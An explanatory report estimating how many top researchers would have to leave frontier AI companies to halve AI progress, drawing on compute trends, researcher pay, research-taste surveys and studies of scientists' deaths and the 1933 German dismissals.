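# Talent and attention as limits on AI research: how far would losing or distracting individual researchers slow frontier progress?

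## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies rely on enormous numbers of specialised chips and a far smaller number of people who know how to build better models with them. Such people are scarce, and a common claim in the industry is that a few hundred of them determine how fast the whole field advances. If that is right, frontier progress, the rate at which the best systems improve, would drop noticeably when some of them left. Their departure would have little effect if compute (computing power) determines the rate instead, or if colleagues quickly fill the gaps.

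In 2026 Terence Coelho asked on LessWrong, a forum where many people who study AI risk post, for the rough size of *n*, the number of technical researchers who would have to quit for frontier progress to run at half speed over the next year. Coelho later specified that the researchers who quit would be those whose absence would slow progress most, chosen by someone who knew the record of every researcher at the top companies, and that the companies could hire replacements at once. This makes *n* as small as possible, since a random group would have to be larger to have the same effect. How much larger depends on how unequal researchers' contributions are, which is what Coelho most wanted to know.

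Half speed can be defined using an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) came out. Half speed would be 7 points a year. After twelve months at that pace, the best system would reach the score that the old trend would have reached after six, so Coelho is in effect asking what it would take to delay the frontier by half a year.

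### Leaving, moving and losing time

The effect of a researcher quitting depends on where they go next. When a researcher retires or takes up medical research, the world has one fewer person doing frontier work until somebody fills the place. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic doesn't change the world's supply of frontier researchers. The move does delay some work, because projects are left unfinished and the researcher takes weeks to settle in, but it may also help the new employer, because the researcher knows which experiments have already failed elsewhere. A headline about a company losing a famous scientist to a competitor is therefore weak evidence about the pace of the field, even if the loss is bad for that company.

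Researchers can also stay in their jobs but lose part of their working time, for example to a reorganisation or management duties. If a hundred people each lose one day in five, the lost hours equal those of twenty absent colleagues, but no vacancies open, so nobody hires replacements. However, the hundred keep everything they know, and people who are short of time usually drop their least useful tasks first.

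### Where progress comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, names three inputs to frontier progress: compute, data and algorithms. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly three each year, though the data are consistent with any factor from two to six.

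These rates allow a first, crude check on Coelho's question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that they are usually combined by multiplying compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute". Five times the compute and three times the efficiency make fifteen times the effective compute. Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor, so the credit can be divided using logarithms. Algorithms get log 3 / log 15, or about 41%, and compute gets the other 59%. By this estimate, if algorithmic progress stopped for a year while compute kept growing at the same rate, frontier progress would slow by about two fifths, which is less than half.

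The result is sensitive to the inputs. The Epoch AI essay puts all software progress, including better data, at around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, software accounts for 59% of frontier progress, and losing about 85% of software progress would halve the frontier's speed. Large training runs also need skilled people to keep them going, so departures could reduce compute's contribution too. The essay also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which fits badly with any account that attributes most progress to chips.

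*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text word by word, to Transformers, which process a whole passage at once. The other, Chinchilla scaling, was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger efficiency gains as compute grows. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The 88% figure depends on extrapolating such trends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it deserves some caution.

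If it holds even roughly, it could mean that a handful of inventors mattered enormously. Or it could mean that they mattered only for a short while, after which anyone with enough chips could get the gain. The second reading carries more weight for a slowdown over a single year, since nobody who left in 2018 could have deprived the field of the Transformer, which had been published the year before.

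### A researcher's week

What would be missing if a particular researcher were gone? *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. In practice, researchers repeat these steps. Someone suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics, writes the code, assembles the data, starts a small training run, and watches it for signs of failure. They then have to decide whether the improvement is real and whether it would survive in a model a thousand times larger. Researchers also spend some of the week waiting. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take and the compute for large ones among the possible bottlenecks. Some new methods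 work only at large scale, so small tests can miss them.

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their work. Six stressed how much planning and hypotheses matter, but their descriptions suggest that these take little time. Coding and debugging took far more, even for senior people. One researcher had spent at least a month programming variants of a single technique.

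Since 2024, AI agents have taken over part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems. But much work remains besides writing code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier company, such as rescuing a training run that has gone wrong and deciding whether to test a promising recipe in a larger trial.

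The latter decisions require research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares AI systems with human experts, separates this skill from programming. One participant, the "Researcher", decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a coding agent writes and runs all the experiment code. The experiments are limited to 40 hours on a single chip, and the main difficulty is using those hours well. If agents can do the coding, losing a researcher mostly means losing this kind of judgement, plus whatever that person knew about the company's systems and never wrote down.

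### Bottlenecks, substitution and replacement

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output most. If a bakery with one oven hires a third baker and bakes no more bread, the oven is the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including compute for experiments, data and human labour. Human labour could be a bottleneck if AI agents can help with only some parts of the work, for example because they lack taste.

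How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The elasticity is near zero for buses and bus drivers, because an extra bus is useless without a driver, and high for shovellers and mechanical diggers, because one digger can do the work of many shovellers.

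The textbook formula for research output *Y* from labour *L* and experiment compute *E*, when both count equally, is *Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − ρ). If *L* and *E* both start at 1 and half the researchers leave, output falls by 50% when the elasticity is zero, by 29% when it is one, and by 25% when the inputs are perfect substitutes.

A low elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers makes researchers expendable only if compute is the scarce input, a condition people often overlook. In a bakery with too few bakers, a second oven adds no bread, and a baker's resignation means less bread immediately.

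In a note by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the author guesses that Anthropic's overall research would run twice as fast only if AI tools made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive, because researchers would still have to share the same compute. If the same relationship held in reverse, researchers' total effort would have to fall to two sevenths of its present level before research ran at half speed. This is one person's guess, and the relationship may be different when effort falls.

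Replacement is the work others do in place of someone absent. When a teacher falls ill, a substitute takes the class, and the pupils lose only the difference between the two lessons. An absent AI researcher's substitute may be a colleague, a new hire, an AI agent, or a rival company that develops the same method. Speed matters as much as quality. Over Coelho's one-year window, a hire who contributes nothing for six months and then fully matches the person who left makes up half the loss.

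### Average and marginal contribution

Suppose a researcher finds a method that halves the cost of training, and a colleague would have found the same method three months later. Without the researcher, the company would have lost only three months of the saving, though the researcher will get credit for all of it in any history of the company.

The average contribution is total output divided by the number of people, *Y*/*L*. The marginal contribution is how much output falls when one person leaves. The ratio of the marginal to the average is the elasticity of output with respect to an input, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in output that follows a one-percent change in the input, with everything else held fixed. This differs from the elasticity of substitution, although the two are related. With an output elasticity of 0.5, a typical departure reduces output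 by half the average contribution.

Many scientists have had a colleague who was only a few months behind them, or even slightly ahead. Alonzo Church recast Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof in 1936, and Alan Turing did so by another route in a paper dated 1937. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for such cases among 12,564 much-cited papers that had displaced the work they built on, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and ignored the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple versions of one breakthrough, and found such multiples often enough to conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

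Two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, so this measure can overcount simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) has firmer cases, since 34 of its 80 annotated papers openly mention an independent discovery of the same thing. Neither study establishes how long the second discovery would have taken without the first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect when breakthroughs happen, and the answer to a question about one year depends almost entirely on timing.

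Adding up estimates of each researcher's marginal contribution also tends to understate the effect of a group departure. Logic would have lost little without either Church or Turing, because the other was there, but losing both would have done far more damage than the sum of those two small losses. Coelho's *n* researchers leave together, and the colleague who was three months behind may well be among them.

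### Who wants to know

Companies have the clearest reason to ask this question, because they must decide how much it is worth to keep a researcher. Governments face it when they set immigration rules, which may only move a researcher to a laboratory in another country, and when they consider proposals to limit research. To judge those proposals, they need to know how much limiting people would slow progress if chips stay plentiful.

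Others ask because they want AI development to go more slowly. Katja Grace made an early case for this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend a decade on extremely hard technical problems yet dismiss slowing down as too ambitious. By slowing down she meant reducing the overall speed, moving people and money from riskier work to other work, or halting some kinds of system until there was strong confidence in their safety. She noted that the phrase made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they stopped thinking about duller options such as shared rules between companies, chip regulation, or agreements among researchers not to do work they considered dangerous. She also pointed to precedents for restraint, including human cloning and the early moratorium on recombinant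 DNA experiments.

Grace took the most trouble over the objection that the careful would slow down and the reckless would win. She answered with a game in which two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone takes 10 from the other, but any building carries a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If the other player builds, a player loses 6 on average by building and 10 by abstaining, so building is better. If the other player abstains, a player loses 1 on average by building and nothing by abstaining. The best choice is therefore to do whatever the other player does, which makes the situation more a problem of trust than a race. Grace acknowledged that she made up the payoffs, and with a much lower chance of disaster the game becomes an ordinary arms race.

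Her only estimate of how many people it would take was a guess that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown, and she admitted she had little evidence for it. Those leaders would slow progress by changing what their companies do, which is a different mechanism from the absence of *n* researchers. She tentatively concluded that some efforts to slow AI are probably worthwhile, and that the idea at least deserves thought.

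By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to resign. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that no single lab can realistically slow down on its own. A researcher considering resigning alone faces a similar problem, because the employer can hire a replacement.

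## Top researchers' pay and how unequal their contributions are

### How many people can build a frontier model

Published figures for how many people can build a frontier model are mostly hearsay. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist with more than a decade of experience investing in AI wrote in early 2025 that an accomplished but unnamed technologist had once guessed that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor thought the number had grown since. The Blaze, an American news site, quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao as putting it at "only a couple hundred people in the world". Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025), based on interviews with a dozen people who had helped recruit AI researchers, gave a range from a dozen to a thousand. Digital Watch's *Silicon Valley fights over AI elite*, covering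 the same story, starts the range at a few dozen.

Staff counts are far higher. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates how many people an international ban on frontier research would have to cover. It puts technical staff at the frontier companies roughly in the thousands, and the wider pool of people with relevant skills roughly in the tens of thousands. According to the think tank IFP, well over a thousand employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which gives a minimum for their total staff, technical or not.

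The small and large figures can both be right, just as a hospital may employ two thousand people of whom four can transplant a heart. The technologist seems to have meant the number of people who could build a frontier model from scratch. That number is a poor guide to *n*, the number whose departure would halve the speed of progress, because the colleagues who stay behind would still have the code, the last model and the records of earlier experiments. It also leaves out someone who could never lead a training run but may be the only person who understands why a particular cluster of chips keeps failing.

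The investor expects a shortage because frontier work often requires a doctorate in the right subject, which takes years to earn. That reason is more useful than the number. If it is true, companies that lost many people at once would have to replace most of them with people who are already trained, and over a single year they would mostly be hiring from each other.

### What companies pay

Companies behave as if a few researchers matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of an AI postdoc, a researcher in a temporary university job after the doctorate, at about $50,000 a year. Most researchers at frontier companies earn around $1 million, and the best paid earn over $30 million, some 600 times the postdoc's pay. These figures are rough, and the one for the best paid comes from news reports.

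News reports tend to mix yearly pay with one-off bonuses and shares that pay out over several years. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. The company had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to stop people from leaving for Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by one of OpenAI's founders. Some of these deals committed the researcher to only one more year, according to Digital Watch. It also mentions packages of $20 million a year at Google DeepMind.

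Meta offered much more in a hiring campaign that drew people from several rivals. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years for the person who had overseen AI models at Apple. Apple declined to match it. Meta also offered the co-founder of a start-up a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion. The co-founder turned it down, then joined Meta a few months later.

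The pay gap between top AI researchers in industry and those in universities was already widening before ChatGPT. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago linked publication records to US census data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2001, the top 1% in industry earned $595,000 and the top 1% in universities earned $301,000, in 2015 dollars. By about 2019, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, so the ratio had grown from two to five. The rise in industry pay coincided with the advances in image recognition that began in 2012.

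### How a small edge in skill can earn a hundred times as much

Epoch AI's essay argues that researchers' pay would be very unequal even if the best-paid were only slightly better than everyone else, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and hardly anyone remembers who came second. Taylor Swift earned an estimated $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other extremely popular singers earned $5–25 million, though few people would say she sings several times as well as they do.

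The effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, but any number of people can watch the same film. So top earners are further above the median among actors than among truck drivers: the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors and 1.4 times for truck drivers. The effect also requires that quantity can't easily make up for quality. Two slower sprinters can't add their speeds together to match the fastest one, so the fastest can earn much more.

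AI research meets both requirements. ChatGPT serves close to a billion users with the same few models, so one improvement to a model reaches everybody. More researchers are a poor substitute for better ones because the companies are short of compute and can test only a limited number of ideas at full scale.

Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher gets them from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would pick the same experiments and get the same two insights.

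The essay gives no salaries for this example, so the figures here are invented. Suppose each insight is worth $50 million to the company, and plenty of very good researchers will work for $500,000 a year. Hiring the superstar instead of one of them brings in one more insight. If two companies want the same superstar, they will bid the salary up to about $50.5 million. The superstar then earns about 101 times as much as the very good researcher for producing 1.5 times as many insights.

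The superstar's salary depends on these assumptions. If the market were a hundredth of the size, an insight would be worth $500,000 and the superstar would earn $1 million, only twice the ordinary salary. If the company had unlimited compute and its researchers all had different ideas, it could get three insights by hiring the equivalent of one and a half very good researchers for $750,000. No company would then pay the superstar more than that.

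A shortage of compute makes it more important to choose the right experiments, because a company can't make up for a bad choice by running another experiment. Researchers therefore don't necessarily matter less when compute is the bottleneck. Such a company might hardly notice losing its fiftieth-best researcher and still suffer from losing its best.

How much losing researchers hurts a company depends on who stays. Epoch AI points to a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently, like people picking apples from one tree, and find new ones at a rate proportional to how many remain. The value of each additional researcher of the same quality therefore falls exponentially. A company with twenty superstars would lose little if one left, but more than nineteen times as much if nineteen did.

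### What pay reveals about output

In the invented example, the pay gap was a hundredfold, and the company lost a third of its insights when the superstar left. That loss would be serious, but far smaller than someone would predict from the salaries. Real salaries also reflect several things besides research skill.

Trade secrets are one reason a top researcher's pay can overstate what the world would lose if they retired. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and a competitor may be willing to pay a fortune for that knowledge. But if the researcher leaves the field, the old employer still has whatever results it wrote down.

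Many of the best-paid researchers also manage teams. Without one of them, a lab could lose more than one researcher's work, since they decide what dozens of others do, or less if a deputy already runs the team day to day. Salary is not enough to tell which case applies.

Competition between companies also raises pay. If being first to automate large parts of human work is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, a company should pay a great deal for even a slightly better chance of winning. Much of that money buys an advantage over rivals, which doesn't speed up the field. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no social benefit. Google DeepMind's noncompete clauses are a clear example. According to Fortune, the company reportedly keeps some departing researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, paying their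 normal salary while they have no active work. This delays the rival but produces no research for Google DeepMind.

The Becker Friedman Institute has evidence that pay depends on the employer as well as the person. When AI researchers move permanently from a university to a company, their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar people who change jobs within academia. They also write 65% fewer papers a year and produce 530% more patents. Their ability is unlikely to have changed when they moved. Some of the rise in earnings may come from companies picking people who were about to do well anyway, but a good part probably comes from the larger market and better equipment that a company offers.

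A company that pays one star $30 million a year could instead hire thirty researchers at the usual $1 million, so it evidently believes that the thirty would add less. Epoch AI concedes that companies may be poorly calibrated about researcher quality, which nobody has a good way to measure. But if they are right, an employer can't make up for a lost star by hiring more people. It needs someone nearly as good, and there may not be anyone available within a year.

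### Estimates of research taste

A more direct approach is to ask people who have worked with these researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did this in *Takeoff Forecast* to help predict how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research itself. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, and the rest presumably came from skills such as engineering.

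Eight of the authors' friends are a small sample, and the question is strange because no such company has ever existed. People asked to imagine the best researcher may also think of whoever had the most famous success, which could have been partly luck. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salary differences to support the claim that skill varies widely, but Rosen's effect makes these weak evidence.

They then guessed that a real company is halfway between the two imaginary ones in multiplicative terms, so it is 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company, and the all-best company is 2.5 times as fast as the real one. Their guess implies, though they don't say so, that if everyone at a real company were exactly as good as its median researcher, software progress would run at 40% of its present speed, even with the same number of researchers.

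In December 2025 the same forecasters and their colleagues published a new version, the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it, measures research taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so the best researcher in a thousand would get as much from ten experiments as the median researcher gets from 37. According to the post, only some of the model's numbers are based on data, and the others are "intuitive guesses".

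The model also assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation up in rank multiplies taste by the same factor. Given a top value of 3.7, that factor is about 1.5. Someone better than 84% of researchers has a taste of about 1.5, and someone better than 98% has about 2.3.

The evidence for this comes from a survey of twelve people, whose answers allow a comparison between the median researcher, one at the 90th percentile and the very best. If the lognormal shape is right, taste should grow at the same rate per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as it does from the median to the top. The ratio of the two rates was 1.01 when "the top" meant the best of a thousand people and 0.95 when it meant the best of a hundred. Both ratios fit the lognormal shape well, but the forecasters treat this result with great caution. The respondents gave impressions,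 and hardly anyone has worked closely enough with a thousand researchers to know what the best of them is like.

The two estimates of the best researcher's advantage, 3.25 and 3.7, are close, but they lead to very different conclusions about a company, because the AI Futures Model treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. In a lognormal distribution with this little spread, the average is only about 9% above the median, so making everyone as good as the median researcher would lower the company's taste by less than 10%. Under the earlier guess, the reduction would be about 45% if the factor of 3.25 for choosing experiments is split in the same way as the 6.25.

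The disagreement is about whether one researcher's good judgement improves other people's work. Averaging makes sense if each researcher spends their own share of the compute independently. In practice a few senior people often decide what hundreds of others will work on, so their taste affects far more than their own share of the experiments. The forecasters accept that averaging may be too simple for this reason. If averaging is wrong, losing the people who set directions would matter much more than the figure of 3.7 implies, until someone equally good replaced them.

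Taste can be tested directly, but the tests so far reveal little about how it is distributed. *TasteVal* recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and found that their performance varied widely. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeats of the same training run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Others could copy this habit, which suggests that part of the gap between the best and the rest would close if the best left good notes. *TasteVal* also gave the experts their research problem, so it didn't test how well they choose problems, which may be where people differ most.

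### Published science and two kinds of inequality

A factor of 3.7 is surprisingly small compared with the inequality in publication records. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers published by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *k* papers was roughly 1/*k*² of the number with one, a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every hundred authors who publish a single paper, about 25 publish two, 11 publish three, and only one publishes ten. About 60% of all authors publish just once. Citations are even more unequal, since most papers get few and a handful get tens of thousands.

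Some of this inequality has little to do with how much people contribute. The head of a large laboratory may be an author on every paper it produces, and well-known scientists attract citations partly because they are well known. Lotka's count also includes people who wrote one paper as students and then left science. Frontier companies don't employ people like that as researchers for long. As Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, a company tries to hire only above some cutoff, so its researchers should differ less from one another than the whole population of authors does.

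The estimates may also understate how much researchers differ in taste. They measure the value of an average experiment, whereas the history of a field may depend on a few exceptional ones. If finding something like the Transformer requires three or four good choices of experiment in a row, a researcher who is twice as likely to make each choice well could be 8 to 16 times as likely to find it.

Multiplication also produces a lognormal distribution. If research output is the product of several separate abilities, such as inventing algorithms, engineering and coordinating large clusters of chips, then people who are somewhat above average at all of them will be far ahead overall. Epoch AI notes that this alone could produce a wide spread in pay. But very few people are exceptional at every ability, so the number of researchers falls off quickly at the extreme top. In the AI Futures Model's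 version, the threshold for the top 0.1% is about 1.4 times the threshold for the top 1%, and the threshold for the top 0.01% is only 1.3 times the one for the top 0.1%.

A Pareto distribution, which Lotka's law resembles, does not slacken in this way. In its best-known form, the 80/20 rule, a fifth of the people do four fifths of the work. The same rule applies within that fifth, so 4% of the people do 64% of the work, and 0.8% do 51%. The output needed to reach a group one tenth the size is always about seven times as high. The best researcher in a thousand would be worth about 210 median ones.

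For comparison, in the lognormal distribution with 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile, the top fifth do about a third of the work and the top 4% do 9%. The top 0.8%, which is a hundred people in a field of 12,500 researchers, do little more than 2%, compared with half under the 80/20 rule. Whether a hundred people set the pace of AI therefore depends on which distribution is right.

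## Scientists who died and scientists who were expelled

When a researcher is lost, colleagues, students and competitors change what they do, so even a complete record of that researcher's work would not show how much the loss slows progress. Ordinary resignations are poor evidence of this effect because people tend to leave when a project has stalled or an employer is in trouble, and a slowdown after a departure may have started before it. Better evidence comes from natural experiments, in which events outside researchers' control, and unrelated to how well their research was going, removed some scientists and left similar ones in place. Economists have studied two kinds in detail, early deaths and the Nazi government's expulsion of scientists from German universities.

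The studies all use roughly the same method. They compare the people a scientist left behind with similar people who lost nobody, over the same years. The comparison is needed because output also changes with age and as fields grow or shrink. If output falls by 10% in the first group and by 4% in the second, about 6 percentage points of the fall come from the loss.

### Coauthors of eminent life scientists

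Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, started with 10,349 leading American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes and similar honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. On average they were 57 and had published about 140 papers. The study excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated, because those colleagues might have begun to adjust beforehand.

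The 112 stars who died had written papers with 5,267 people on the staff of American medical schools. The economists matched 96% of these coauthors with coauthors of stars who were still alive. The two people in each pair had careers of similar length, similar output up to the death, and a similar history of working with their star. The economists measured output as papers per year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

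After the death, coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to their matches. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by 5.3%. The decline built up slowly, became statistically clear only after three or four years, and showed no sign of reversing. Grief would probably have caused a sharp drop followed by recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors took a while to use up the star's last ideas, and that they may not have felt the absence until they next applied for a grant, since grants usually last three to five years.

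The average star in the data had 47 coauthors, so a 5% fall in their output added up to the entire output of two and a half people, on top of the loss of the star's own future papers. Within this group, losing a star therefore reduced output by more than the papers the star would have written.

Coauthors lost most when they worked on problems similar to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues report a fall of 12.2% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's. Coauthors at the star's institution did no worse than those far away. Frequent coauthors did slightly worse than occasional ones, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Most pairs had already stopped working together by the time the star died, and on average their last joint paper had come out nine years earlier. Coauthors of the most cited stars also seemed to lose more, though the statistical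 support for this is weaker, while coauthors of the best-funded stars did not.

The economists conclude that the coauthors lost a source of ideas rather than access to money or contacts. They call their case circumstantial because they couldn't check every favor a famous scientist might do for a friend, such as putting in a word with a journal editor.

### Newcomers after a death

*Superstar Extinction* covered only the star's coauthors. A later paper by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), shares two authors with it and looked at everyone else in the star's field. It studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after a long illness. The title refers to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die.

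To define a star's fields without relying on anyone's opinion, they took each paper the star published as senior author in the last five years of life. They then used a tool in PubMed, a database of medical research, to find the papers closest to it in topic. For a 1998 paper on yeast from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz, the tool returned 72 others. Doing this for every paper produced 3,076 very small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers that living stars had published in the same journals and years.

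In the subfields that lost a star, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the two changes together imply a net rise of a little over 5%. The direct estimate for all authors is a 5.2% rise, but it is too imprecise to be sure that the total rose at all. The gain from non-collaborators grew over time and took about five years to fully offset the collaborators' decline.

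The collaborators' loss here is much larger than the 8.2% in the earlier study, but the 8.2% covers all of a coauthor's work, while this figure covers only work in the subfield. A coauthor who switches topics after the death lowers the subfield's count without publishing less overall.

Many of the additional papers were good. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that reached the top 1% of all medical papers by citations, while the number in the bottom three quarters hardly changed. Most of the people behind the growth came from other fields and had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than being the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent papers and on work from outside it.

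Few of the stars could have used control over grants or journals to keep newcomers out while they were alive, since only three of the 452 had sat on a panel awarding government grants in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal. More newcomers arrived when the star had been more eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging a famous person had deterred them. Fewer newcomers appeared to enter subfields where researchers mostly worked with one another, or where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, though these last two comparisons are only correlations.

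The recovery is less complete than it sounds, because the study left the star's own papers out of every count. The newcomers made up for what the collaborators stopped doing, but not necessarily for what the star would have done. A newcomer who takes up yeast genetics also writes less about something else, so a subfield can recover partly at the expense of its neighbours. Five years is also a long time for anyone interested in the next twelve months. Still, the study is the best evidence that an eminent person can hold a field back in some ways while pushing it forward in others, and that some departures might even speed research up.

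### Inventors and their coworkers

Inventors who file patents are closer to the staff of an AI company than medical professors are, because most of them work for employers, while medical professors run their own laboratories and choose their own collaborators. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012 and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. Most were not stars, and on average they had applied for two and a half patents. The economists matched each of them with a living inventor who had the same year of birth and the same number of applications. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

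Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. Averaged over all the years after the death, their number of patents fell by about 9%, but by only about 3% when patents with the person who had died were excluded, so most of the decline was in joint work with that person.

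The survivors didn't find new partners, which Jaravel and colleagues attribute to the loss of team-specific capital, the skills and knowledge that are useful only with one particular collaborator. Two people who have run several projects together know how to divide the work and which of the other's hunches to trust, and neither can use that knowledge with a new partner. The data fit this explanation quite well, since survivors lost more when they had worked with the dead inventor for longer, more recently, or on a larger share of their patents.

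Survivors lost more income when the co-inventor who died had been a high earner, and had no detectable loss when the co-inventor had earned clearly less than they did. Losing an inventor in the top 2% by citations did much more harm than losing an average one.

Coworkers who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor did not see their earnings fall, and they went on to produce slightly more patents than the comparison group. This result covers 13,828 people in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees. One possible reason is that the death opened up a promotion or freed resources for someone else's project. So a company may lose much less than the dead inventor's closest partners do.

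However, Jaravel and colleagues warn against concluding that coworkers don't need each other. Even if a firm's inventors depended on one another completely, the measured effect of losing one could be zero because the firm can replace that person.

Teams can also outlast their employer. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that inventors who relied on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their company went bankrupt. But former collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. If the same holds in AI, the field loses less when a team moves to a competitor together than when its members scatter.

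### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from public employment, including the universities. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough to lose a post. According to Onozuka's 2012 Japanese review of the research, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, 13–18% of researchers at German universities lost their jobs in 1933 and 1934. Those dismissed were better scientists than average, and several had won Nobel prizes. Many emigrated straight away and almost stopped collaborating with the colleagues who stayed.

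The law affected departments very unevenly. Even within one university, one department might lose more than half its scholars while another lost none. The economist Fabian Waldinger used this variation in a series of papers. For *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he assembled records of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and tested whether those who kept their posts became less productive when their departments lost many colleagues, or very good ones. He found no evidence that they did.

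Losing a coauthor of average quality, by contrast, reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to Jaravel and colleagues, who compare Waldinger's results with their own. They also cite a study by Alexander Oettl in which coauthors who lost a star immunologist saw their output fall by 16%. The figures are similar even though the settings range from German chemistry in the 1930s to American invention in the 2000s. In each case, losing a close collaborator reduced output much more than losing someone who only worked in the same building.

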